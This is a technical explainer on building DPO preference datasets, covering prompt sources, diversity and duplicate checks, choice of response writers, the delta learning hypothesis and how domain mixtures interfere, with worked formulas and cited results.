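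Some researchers keep preference prompts separate from SFT prompts, which makes for a cleaner experiment. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* does this, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses only unique prompts that are absent from SFT. For a team trying to build the best model, the Tülu 3 results suggest using new prompts first when they are available, without discarding useful SFT prompts just to avoid overlap.

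### Where the prompts come from

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* compared real user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of conversations, with synthetic prompts written by a language model. The same 8B SFT model answered both sets, and a reward model labelled the pairs. Training on the real prompts gave a higher average reward and win rate over three runs. MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show any difference.

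The validation and SFT prompts for that comparison also came from the same log. The experiment therefore supports training on prompts that resemble those the model will be used or tested on. It doesn't show that human prompts are better in general, and a team building a tool for lawyers might do better with synthetic legal questions than with a log of casual chat.

Benchmark-style questions usually have answers that a program can check, which makes their labels cheaper and more reliable. But they may overlap with the benchmarks used for evaluation, as the TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback did.

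Synthetic prompts can target a skill that rarely appears in logs. For the Tülu 3 persona prompts, a language model writes requests that suit an invented person. In the instruction-following version, each prompt includes constraints that the answer must meet. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt to relax one constraint, and a response to the rewritten prompt becomes the rejected response to the original. This rejected response reads well but breaks exactly one constraint, so the model learns little besides that constraint from the pair. These pairs raised both IFEval and the overall average, but persona prompts for mathematics and code did not help.

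A team can also filter prompts by quality. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rate the prompts in five public datasets. The model rated more than 75% of the prompts good or excellent in four of the datasets, but rated 35% average or worse in the fifth, HelpSteer. In most of the datasets, a reward model gave higher scores to the chosen responses to better prompts. Djuhera and colleagues take this as evidence that poor prompts may weaken alignment.

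That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. A reward model trained on comparisons only has to rank answers to the same prompt, so its scores for answers to different prompts may not share a scale. A clear prompt can also raise the scores of both responses equally without changing the difference between them, which is what DPO learns from.

### Measuring diversity

A dataset can have 200,000 unique prompts that cover only a few kinds of task. The simplest way to check is to have an LLM judge tag each prompt by task. Djuhera and colleagues used 12 categories and found that information-seeking prompts made up 38% of the Tülu 3 preference data and 51% of HelpSteer. Editing, role-playing, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2% to 6%.

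Tags are easy to read but coarse, so researchers also use embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers such that similar texts lie close together. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes several measures. For partition entropy, it groups the whole pool of data into 1,000 clusters and computes how evenly a dataset spreads over them:

$$H=-\sum_{k} p_k\log p_k$$

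Here p_k is the share of the dataset in cluster k, and the exponential of H gives an effective number of clusters. If the prompts are spread evenly over all 1,000 clusters, the effective number is 1,000. If half the prompts fall in one cluster and the rest are spread evenly over the other 999, it is about 63.

The Vendi score measures diversity without grouping items into clusters. As *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) explains, it starts from a matrix of the similarities between every two items, scales the matrix so that its eigenvalues add up to one, and takes the exponential of their entropy. The result is an effective number of distinct items, from 1 when all are identical to n when all n are completely dissimilar. For example, if a set of four prompts contains two unrelated prompts, each appearing twice, the scaled eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the score is 2.

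With cosine similarity, the similarity matrix has no more nonzero eigenvalues than the embedding has dimensions. A 1,024-dimensional embedding therefore can't give a Vendi score above 1,024, even for a million prompts, so the score is better for comparing datasets than for counting their distinct prompts. The calculation also takes little compute, because the nonzero eigenvalues can be found from a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix.

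*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) distinguishes measures like these, which describe a dataset's global structure, from distance-based measures, such as each item's distance from its nearest neighbours. Distance-based measures are better at revealing near-duplicates. Some measures grow with the size of the dataset, so a fair comparison uses random subsets of equal size. The package *emb-diversity* (2026) implements most of these measures.

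None of these scores measures the effect of diversity on benchmark results. Measuring it would take an experiment with a fixed number of pairs, say 60,000, spread over 60,000 prompts in one run and 10,000 in another. Most published comparisons change other things too. *BridgeAlign* (2026) compares its synthetic data with ten baselines, with all datasets at 210,000 samples, but the responses differ along with the prompts.

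Djuhera and colleagues revised their mixture of 187,000 pairs by adding 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning prompts of average quality, which their earlier filter had rejected. The average over 14 benchmarks rose from 55.36 to 56.04 for a Llama model and from 61.62 to 62.05 for a Qwen model. They attribute the gain to the added prompts. But by their figures, the information-seeking share rose from 33.4% to 38.7%, an increase of about 11,000 pairs, which is more than 3,000 added prompts could produce. Either the mixture changed in other ways or the shares are wrong, so the gain can't be attributed to those prompts.

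Besides choosing prompts for variety, a team can rank them by how much the rewards of their responses vary, as *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) does.

### Checking for duplicates

Duplicates often enter when a team merges public datasets. The Tülu 3 mix contains 41,635 pairs built on UltraFeedback prompts. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* counted 41,633 prompts that appear in both those pairs and its own filtered copy of UltraFeedback. Anyone who combines the two datasets gets those prompts twice, with different responses and perhaps conflicting labels. Djuhera and colleagues removed this overlap from their mixture.

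A team can find most duplicates in five steps:

1. Put every prompt into a standard form (lower case, single spaces) and include the system message and any earlier turns, because the same last question can mean different things in different conversations. Count the distinct prompts and the number of pairs for each.
2. Look for identical pairs and for contradictions, where the same two responses appear with opposite labels.
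3. Compare the prompts with the SFT data and with every benchmark that the team plans to use. Record the overlap with SFT, and remove the overlap with benchmarks.
4. Embed the prompts and find each one's nearest neighbour. Read about 50 neighbouring pairs at each of several levels of similarity, and set the threshold at the level where most of them ask for the same thing.
5. Group the near-duplicates and cap the number of pairs per group. When setting data aside for validation, move whole groups, or the model will be tested on prompts that it has practically seen.

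Estimating the near-duplicate rate from a small random sample requires searching the full dataset for each sampled prompt's neighbours. Searching only within the sample makes a set full of duplicates look clean, because a 1% sample contains both copies of a duplicated prompt only about once in 10,000 cases.

The similarity threshold also has to be set carefully for instruction-following data. Most embedding models place "Write a poem about a goldfish" close to the same request with the added rule that every sentence must start with g, but the second prompt tests a different skill. The Tülu 3 team made 65,530 pairs by adding constraints to existing instructions, and a similarity filter could delete many of them.

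## Choosing the models that write the responses

Most open recipes draw responses from a large pool of models and pay a judge to rate them. A much cheaper method, introduced in 2025, uses two small models to write every pair and always treats the response from the larger of the two as the better one. It matched the expensive method in one set of experiments and did much worse in another.

### The pooled pipeline

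UltraFeedback set the pattern for the expensive method by collecting responses from a pool of open and proprietary models of different sizes and families. The Tülu 3 pipeline also has four randomly drawn models answer each prompt. A judge rates the responses, and the pipeline pairs the best one with a lower-rated one. Tülu 3 mainly updated the pool, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, adding some stronger recent models, and using open substitutes for models that were no longer available.

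Drawing the models at random helps balance their habits between the chosen and rejected responses. If all the models in the pool are equally good, each of the four responses has a one-in-four chance of being chosen and the same chance of being rejected, so every model's habits appear equally often on both sides. Some of this balance is lost if one model always gives the best response. In a pool of ten, that model would take part in 40% of the draws and write 40% of the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones.

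Some Tülu 3 preference pairs contain one response from the SFT model and one from another model. Including these pairs gave better benchmark results than using only other models' responses.

The team also tested the pipeline on the prompts of three public preference datasets (HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref), discarding the original responses and labels and generating new ones. Models trained on the regenerated sets scored higher than models trained on the originals. Because regeneration changed both the models that wrote the responses and the labels, we can't tell from this test which change mattered.

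A comparison of judges suggests that the labels mattered less, at least among competent judges. Five judges labelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, and the team trained a model on each set of labels. The average score was 57.3 with GPT-4o's labels, 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B's, 57.0 with GPT-4 Turbo's, 56.9 with GPT-4o mini's and 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B's. The gaps between the first four are too small to trust from single runs. The model trained on Llama 3.1 70B's labels scored about two points lower than the one trained on GPT-4o's on both AlpacaEval and IFEval, which may be a real difference. UltraFeedback's responses vary a lot in quality, so they are probably easy to rank, and the judges might disagree more about pairs of strong responses.

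In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, a reward model and an LLM judge ranked the responses to 10,000 prompts differently, and DPO worked better on the data that the reward model had filtered. The paper doesn't report how much better.

The Tülu 3 team's mixes beat UltraFeedback by 3.3 points at 70B and 1.8 points at 8B, and the team mainly attributes the larger lead at 70B to the models that wrote the responses. If UltraFeedback's response models were too weak for the larger model, then response models have to improve along with the model being trained, and each new generation needs a more expensive dataset. However, the mixes also differed from UltraFeedback in size and subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the response models.

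### The case for strong chosen responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested how much the quality of each response matters. The researchers started from the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model, which had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 12.7% before DPO, and used 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, they collected responses from the original dataset, its Tülu 3 version and Mistral models, scored them with a 27B reward model, and kept five, labelled Best, High, Medium, Low and Worst. They then built datasets from different combinations of these tiers and averaged the results over three seeds.

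| Chosen | Rejected | Mean score gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 |

Raising the chosen response from Low to Best added 10.7 points, or about 2.7 per unit of reward. Lowering the rejected response from High to Worst added 2.9 points, or about 0.5 per unit. The other benchmarks moved the same way by smaller amounts. With the chosen response raised from Low to Best, MMLU rose from 61.4 to 64.8, TruthfulQA rose from 56.1 to 62.2, and IFEval and GSM8K each gained about a point.

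A smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, showed the same pattern on AlpacaEval. On IFEval, every dataset made from those prompts lowered the model's score from its initial 74.3, with the pairing of Low and Worst lowering it to 66.5.

Improving the chosen response also widens the score gap if the rejected response stays the same, so the researchers ran a second experiment to separate the effects of quality and gap. They built four UltraFeedback datasets that crossed a large or small gap with high or low chosen quality. At a similar gap, higher quality added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval. Wider gaps added 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the chosen responses in those comparisons were also somewhat better, so these gains include some of the effect of quality. To isolate the effect of the gap, the researchers kept the chosen responses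 identical and changed only the rejected ones. Narrowing the gap from 3.54 to 1.92 lowered the score by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 in another dataset raised the score by 0.8. With 805 prompts, neither change is clearly distinguishable from zero.

The paper also offers a theoretical argument. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_c and π_r. The model that minimizes the DPO loss is then

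$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, π_r cancels π_ref and the result is exactly π_c. Based on this, the paper suggests that a model is unlikely to become much better than its chosen responses.

The formula is correct, but that conclusion applies only to the special case. The paper's experiments used β = 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. Suppose responses differ only in whether they have some good trait, and that 40% of chosen responses, 30% of rejected responses and 50% of the reference model's responses have it. The odds of the trait under the reference model are 1 to 1, and the formula multiplies them by (0.4/0.3)¹⁰ ÷ (0.6/0.7)¹⁰, which is about 83. The optimal model would therefore show the trait in 99% of its responses, even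 though only 40% of the chosen responses have it. With β = 1, it would still show the trait in 61%. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

Another experiment in the paper came close to the special case by keeping the chosen responses fixed while the model being trained generated the rejected ones as training progressed. The theory predicts that DPO then behaves almost like SFT on the chosen responses, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. On UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval, and plain SFT on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. Imitation could therefore have provided much of the gain from those responses, but it only works if they are better than the model's own.

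### The case for the gap

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a model can learn from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own, as long as one is better than the other. They first showed this with the number of bold section headings per response, which was 5.9 for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. SFT on responses with three headings lowered that number to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a new heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both responses left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

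The next experiment tested general quality. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts. Training the 8B model to prefer its own responses to the 3B model's raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the 8B model's own responses lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 is tiny, though the results fall in the order the hypothesis predicts.

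The large test reused the roughly 271,000 Tülu 3 prompts and the 8B Tülu 3 SFT model. One small model wrote all the chosen responses, the next smaller model in its family wrote all the rejected ones, and the responses were not judged. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen writer's own score | Rejected writer's own score | 8B model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
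| None (SFT model) | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original, although GPT-4o gave its chosen responses an average of 3.98 out of 5, against 4.44 for the Tülu 3 ones. Building it required no GPT-4o ratings, which Geng and colleagues price at about $10,000, and generating its chosen responses took about 6% of the original computation.

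The 3B Qwen model that wrote the chosen responses is weaker than the SFT model on average, but not on MATH, where it scores 63.1 and the SFT model scores 31.2. The SFT model's rise to 42.6 on MATH after DPO could therefore be ordinary learning from a better writer. IFEval is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because the Qwen model scored 64.0 and DPO still raised the SFT model from 71.3 to 78.6. DPO also raised the SFT model's AlpacaEval score from 12.2 to 36.1, about twice the Qwen model's 17.8.

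Labelling pairs by model size gave nearly the same result as labelling them with a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, half a point different from training on the size labels. This fits the small differences between judges in the Tülu 3 test.

To find out how large the gap must be, Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model to measure the average score gap. Performance after DPO rose with the gap until about 0.55 points on the five-point scale and then stayed flat. The Tülu 3 dataset fell on the same curve. The 21 datasets provide less independent evidence than their number suggests because the same seven models wrote them all, and those models come from one family.

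Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse than it was before DPO. They used the 72B model's responses as the preferred ones and the 32B and 14B models' responses as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues observed that the log-probabilities of both responses fell during training, and they suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behavior. Mislabelling could also explain the decline. When two models are nearly equal, the smaller one must often write the better response, and labelling by size gets all of those pairs wrong. The tiered datasets give this explanation a little support, since pairing Best with High worked well when a reward model had picked the winner for each prompt. Relabelling the 72B pairs with a judge would test it.

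The quality of the chosen responses still mattered up to a point. Geng and colleagues grouped the 21 datasets by the model that wrote the chosen responses and kept the best dataset for each model. The gains from DPO grew until that model was about as strong as the SFT model, then levelled off. The levelling-off is probably real, because the comparison favoured the larger models, with six datasets to pick the best from for the 72B model and one for the 1.5B model. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the chosen responses came from a model stronger than the SFT model, and its gains kept growing as the model writing them got stronger.

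The recipe also worked for a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Its score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and to 54.8 with the preference data its developers had made for it.

### Why a gap between weak models could help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their claim for logistic regression, where a model is a vector of weights and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the true one. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a worse teacher. Write α₀, α_c and α_r for the cosines between the true weights and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The average update moves the student along the difference v between the two teachers' weight vectors (each scaled to length one). Training can improve the student if

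$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_v\rangle\;>\;0$$

where e₀ is the part of the student's weights (also scaled to length one) that points away from the truth, and e_v is the part of v that does. The first term is the useful signal. The second is the harm when the difference between the teachers happens to point the same way as the student's own mistakes.

With an 80% accurate student and teachers at 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the first term is about 0.10. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated to each other, the second term cancels the first once e₀ and e_v have a cosine of about 0.16. Random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 and rarely come near 0.16, so under the theorem most pairs of teachers will work. But language models from different laboratories learn from much of the same text, so their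 errors are probably related. The theorem explains how the method can work, but it doesn't show that real models meet its conditions.

### Whether both can be true

The two positions are closer than their main claims suggest. Both groups trained the same SFT model, and both found that poor chosen responses can still help. In the tiered experiment, pairing Low with Worst doubled the AlpacaEval win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%. Both also found a range in which better chosen responses help a lot. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the AlpacaEval score was 15.8 when the 1.5B Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and 36.1 when the 3B model did. A plateau would also explain why a wider gap had no effect in the tiered datasets, if even the smallest gap there was already past the threshold. Nobody can check that directly, because one group measured the gap in reward-model units and the other on GPT-4o's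 five-point scale.

The two studies disagree about whether improving the chosen responses still helps once they are as good as the model's own. Geng and colleagues found almost no further gain, but in the tiered experiment, moving the chosen response from High to Best still added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval. Part of the disagreement comes from how the gains were measured, because a 5.6-point gain on AlpacaEval alone raises an eleven-benchmark average by only 0.5 points, which would be hard to see on the gap plot. The High responses may also have been worse than the SFT model's own, in which case the results don't conflict. Scoring the SFT model's answers with the same reward model would settle this, but *What Matters in Data for DPO?* does not report such a score.

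For an 8B model, responses from models about as strong as the SFT model can be enough if the chosen response is clearly better than the rejected one. Stronger response models probably help most with chat win rates. Tülu 3's explanation for its larger gain at 70B remains plausible, because the models that wrote UltraFeedback's responses may be too weak for a 70B model but about strong enough for an 8B one.

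### When only two models write every pair

The experiment with bold headings also shows that DPO can amplify a consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses far more than anyone would want. If the same two models write every pair, every habit that separates them becomes a consistent difference that DPO could amplify.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, published in October 2026, puts this in a formula. Take some feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bold text, and suppose that the chosen writer uses it in a share p_c of its responses and the rejected writer in a share p_r. A rule that looks only at this feature picks the chosen response with accuracy

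$$\mathrm{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, a rule that identifies the larger model's responses by their bold text is right 75% of the time without any information about quality. Adding prompts doesn't help, because the two percentages stay the same. Comparing the models across all subjects at once can miss the problem. If one model uses bullet points 50 percentage points more often than the other in mathematics and 50 points less often in chat, the overall gap is zero when the data is split evenly between the two subjects. Within each subject, though, guessing the model from bullet points is still right 75% of the time.

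When a pool of models writes the responses, those from a model that favors bold text are chosen in some pairs and rejected in others, so the differences in bold text tend to cancel out. They don't cancel completely if better models generally use more bold text.

The researchers tested this with a preference dataset made for a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Many models had written its responses, and a judge had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts, had pairs of models from one family write new responses, and always labeled the larger model's response as chosen. Training on the original data raised the average score of each of the six chat models, with a mean gain of 2.2 points. Training on data from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B lowered the scores of three of the six, and the mean change was −0.4 points. For the OLMo model that the dataset was made for, the original data raised the score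 by 4.8 points, while data from five different model pairs changed it by −0.1 points on average.

The researchers ran a fuller set of tests on four of the six chat models. The last column of the table comes from a dataset in which nine models wrote the responses. The researchers sorted these models into three tiers by benchmark scores, took the two responses to each prompt from different tiers, and labeled the one from the higher tier as chosen, without using a judge. The figures are changes in the average score on seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

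| Model in training | Many writers, with a judge | Two writers (mean of five pairs) | Nine writers, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

There is some evidence that habits of style cause the shortfall. During training, the models learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately on the two-writer data (by about 27%) without scoring better on benchmarks. The chosen response was longer in 82% of the Qwen3 4B and 0.6B pairs and in 87% of the Gemma 2 pairs, against 55% in the original data. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length. But when the researchers gave a simple classifier eleven formatting features of responses to school mathematics problems, it separated the chosen from the rejected responses with an AUROC of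 83% for one OLMo 2 pair, and 100% for another pair that they picked as an extreme case. (AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one.)

The researchers did not remove these features and retrain, so the link to benchmark scores is indirect. Their results for individual pairs also weaken the case that diversity itself helps. Averaged over the four models in the table, the OLMo 2 32B and 1B pair raised scores by 0.95 points, almost as much as the 1.01 from nine writers. That pair had almost no length difference, which fits the explanation based on habits. But a team could not have known in advance that the pair would help, since it lowered the one-billion-parameter OLMo model's score by 0.44.

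The learning rate also complicates the comparison. Two-writer data often damaged the models at rates that worked well for the original data, so the researchers extended their search down to 10⁻⁸. Some of the small gains in the middle column may only reflect how little a model changes when trained at such a low rate.

These findings show that the result of Geng and colleagues doesn't transfer reliably. They don't refute it, because the October study never used Geng and colleagues' best pair of writers and mostly trained smaller models, several of them finished chat models instead of SFT checkpoints. In the closest comparison, between the two OLMo 2 SFT models, data from two writers matched the judged data at 7B but fell almost five points short at 1B.

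The study supports keeping a judge if a team already has one. The nine models that wrote the responses were roughly the same as those used for the original dataset, but without the judge they achieved only about 40% of the original dataset's gain. Having a judge compare the actual responses to each prompt seems to matter a good deal, though which judge does it seems to matter little.

A team without a judge should let each writer appear on both sides. The October study also tried seven writers with fixed roles, three always chosen and four always rejected, and the average gain was 0.65 points. The nine-writer version, in which the middle tier wrote chosen responses in some pairs and rejected responses in others, gained 1.01. The difference is small and the writers also changed, but the formula favors the nine-writer design, since even with seven writers, fixed roles can leave the chosen and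 rejected responses with different styles. To check for this, a team can count how often each writer's responses are chosen and rejected in each subject. A writer with 9,000 chosen responses in mathematics and 200 rejected ones is a warning sign, even if its totals over the whole dataset look balanced.

A dataset can also combine strong-against-weak pairs with judged pairs, as the Olmo 3 Instruct data does. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the Olmo 3 developers found that the two kinds of pairs gave complementary signals.

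## Setting the mixture of subjects and skills

A general-purpose model needs preference pairs from several domains, such as chat, mathematics, code, instruction following and safety. Combining sources can help, as it did when Bernardelle and Demartini pooled three datasets, but improving one domain can also make another worse. The 405B Tülu 3 model got better at chat and worse at competition mathematics in the same DPO run.

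### How pairs from one domain change another

Every training step moves the weights a short distance against the average gradient of the batch. Write g_C for the average gradient of the chat pairs, g_M for that of the mathematics pairs, w for the share of mathematics pairs in the batch, and η for the learning rate. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the two losses change by about

$$\Delta L_C\approx-\eta\left[(1-w)\,\lVert g_C\rVert^2+w\,\langle g_C,g_M\rangle\right]$$

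$$\Delta L_M\approx-\eta\left[w\,\lVert g_M\rVert^2+(1-w)\,\langle g_C,g_M\rangle\right]$$

The squared lengths can't be negative, so a domain's own pairs reduce its loss. The other domain's pairs also reduce that loss if the inner product is positive, but increase it if the inner product is negative.

A model has two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and a chat gradient of (2, 1). If the mathematics gradient is (1, 2), the inner product of the two gradients is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. If the mathematics gradient is (−2, 1), the inner product is 2×(−2) + 1×1 = −3. The table shows the change in each loss after one step.

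| Share of mathematics pairs | Chat loss (product 4) | Mathematics loss (product 4) | Chat loss (product −3) | Mathematics loss (product −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.050 | −0.040 | −0.050 | +0.030 |
| 25% | −0.048 | −0.043 | −0.030 | +0.010 |
| 50% | −0.045 | −0.045 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 75% | −0.043 | −0.048 | +0.010 | −0.030 |

With the positive inner product, every mixture lowers both losses, so even a batch of only chat pairs improves mathematics. With the negative one, both losses fall only if mathematics pairs make up between 37.5% and 62.5% of the batch. Some such range exists for any two domains unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so when domains interfere, changing their proportions is usually worth trying before dropping one.

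The range also changes during training, because the DPO gradient of a pair shrinks as its margin grows. A domain that the model has already fitted therefore contributes little to the update, however many pairs it has.

### Measurements of interference

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on one objective at a time, using roughly 2,000 to 9,000 pairs, then tested it on held-out pairs for a second objective. The score is the share of held-out pairs with a positive implicit reward margin relative to the original model, so 50% means no change.

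| Dataset | Trained on | Score on that objective (%) | Other objective | Score on the other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | Harmlessness | 67.0 | Helpfulness | 38.1 |
| Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | Helpfulness | 66.1 | Harmlessness | 41.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 86.1 | Coherence | 51.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 66.0 | Verbosity | 45.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 95.6 | Helpfulness | 51.4 |
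| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 67.3 | Harmlessness | 73.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 85.1 | Honesty | 84.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 82.4 | Instruction following | 85.8 |

Helpfulness and harmlessness pairs hurt each other in the Anthropic data but not in PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels the two separately. So the names of two domains don't predict whether their pairs will interfere. The Anthropic sets share less than 1% of their prompts and contain no pair with opposite labels, so contradictory labels can't explain the interference. A more likely cause is that harmlessness pairs often favor a cautious answer and helpfulness pairs rarely do. In UltraFeedback, training on honesty improved instruction following as much as training on instruction following itself, which suggests that GPT-4's ratings on separate criteria mostly reflect one overall judgment.

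When Bhandari and colleagues then trained the same models on the second objective, they compared its gradient with the first objective's at a few steps and found cosine similarities between −0.007 and 0.028. They conclude that direct opposition between the gradients is probably not the main cause of the losses, and suggest drift and differences in the strength of the two signals instead.

I would not rely on that conclusion yet. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and the noise lengthens both vectors without changing their expected inner product, so the measured cosine moves toward zero. If each noisy estimate were ten times as long as the true average gradient, a true cosine of −0.7 would appear as −0.007. A more direct test is to train briefly on one domain and score held-out pairs from another, as in the table.

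In reinforcement learning, *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) also finds frequent conflicts between chat and mathematics gradients, and their size and frequency vary a lot between parts of the network. It extends an earlier method, which removes from one gradient the component that opposes the other, by applying it to each part of the network separately. In the example above, that would turn the mathematics gradient (−2, 1) into (−0.8, 1.6), which leaves the chat loss unchanged. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts a related technique to preference pairs and reports better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarization and safety.

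### The Tülu 3 mixtures

The Tülu 3 team compared fourteen mixtures on the 8B model by their average score on its development suite. All but the last start from pairs built on reused SFT prompts. The 65,530 "constraint-added" pairs have prompts that add a constraint to an older instruction, and the "WildChat constraint" pairs use real requests that already contained one.

| Sources added to the reused SFT prompts | Average |
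|---|---|
| Constraint-added, WildChat constraint, reused WildChat, regenerated UltraFeedback | 62.27 |
| The same four, plus persona instruction following | 61.99 |
| Constraint-added, WildChat constraint, regenerated UltraFeedback | 61.83 |
| Constraint-added, WildChat constraint, unused WildChat | 61.76 |
| Constraint-added, WildChat constraint | 61.59 |
| Constraint-added, WildChat constraint, reused and unused WildChat, regenerated UltraFeedback | 61.55 |
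| Original UltraFeedback | 61.35 |
| Constraint-added, WildChat constraint, Daring Anteater (instruction following) | 61.29 |
| Constraint-added, WildChat constraint, reused WildChat, regenerated UltraFeedback | 61.25 |
| Constraint-added, WildChat constraint, unused WildChat, regenerated UltraFeedback, CoCoNot (requests to decline) | 61.17 |
| Constraint-added | 60.87 |
| Unused WildChat | 60.86 |
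| Persona instruction following | 60.84 |
| No source listed | 60.54 |

The best and worst of the fourteen mixtures differ by 1.73 points. Chance could explain some or all of that gap, depending on how much the average score varies when a team repeats the same DPO run. If the standard deviation between runs were 0.5 points, fourteen equally good mixtures would show a spread of about 1.7 points by chance, and the highest would score about 0.85 points above their mean, close to the 0.90 observed here.

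The five SFT seeds at 8B scored within 0.3 points of one another, which suggests a smaller standard deviation of about 0.13. In that case, most of the spread in the table would come from real differences between mixtures. But two entries appear to list the same sources, and they score 62.27 and 61.25. Unless that is a misprint, the score for a single mixture can vary by a full point, and the table's ranking means very little.

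The results show that, at 8B, any sensible combination of these sources gives about the same average. Changing the learning rate at 70B moved the average by 3.2 points, so the learning rate is worth tuning before the mixture. Most of the lowest scores came from mixtures with at most one added source, which may be because they had less variety or because they had fewer pairs.

The table can't show what happens to individual skills, because gains on some benchmarks can hide losses on others. The mixtures include different sources, but there is no test of different amounts of the same source, so the table can't be used to decide how much of each to use. None of the fourteen mixtures adds a separate set of mathematics or code pairs.

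Lambert and colleagues separately tested three sets of persona pairs, for mathematics, code and instruction following, by adding them to the reused SFT prompts. The mathematics and code sets did not improve their target scores and slightly lowered the average. The instruction-following set raised both IFEval and the average. In a second experiment with a different baseline, it again raised IFEval significantly but slightly lowered the average, as it did in the table (from 62.27 to 61.99).

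How the team made the pairs may explain some of the difference. In a persona instruction-following pair, the rejected response should break a rule that the chosen response keeps. A mathematics pair is useful only if the label reflects whether the reasoning is correct, which is harder for a judge to assess. The team later improved mathematics with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, which raised the 405B model's MATH score from 59.9 after DPO to 67.3. Some skills may be better trained in that stage than through the preference mixture.

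But reliable labels didn't produce a large gain either. Lambert and colleagues generated more than 66,000 further pairs with added constraints and used a program to keep the roughly 26,000 whose chosen response met the constraint. These pairs raised IFEval by only one point and slightly lowered the average. Combining them with the persona pairs gave the best IFEval score but lowered the average slightly further.

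The team's final 8B mix has the same sources as the second row of the table, so the team accepted an average 0.28 points lower in exchange for better instruction following. Pairs aimed at instruction following make up 35% of the mix, and regenerated UltraFeedback pairs make up 15%. The 70B mix leaves out the persona pairs and adds the 82,783 unused WildChat pairs. Together, these changes lower the instruction-following share to 23%.

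### When criteria disagree about the same pair

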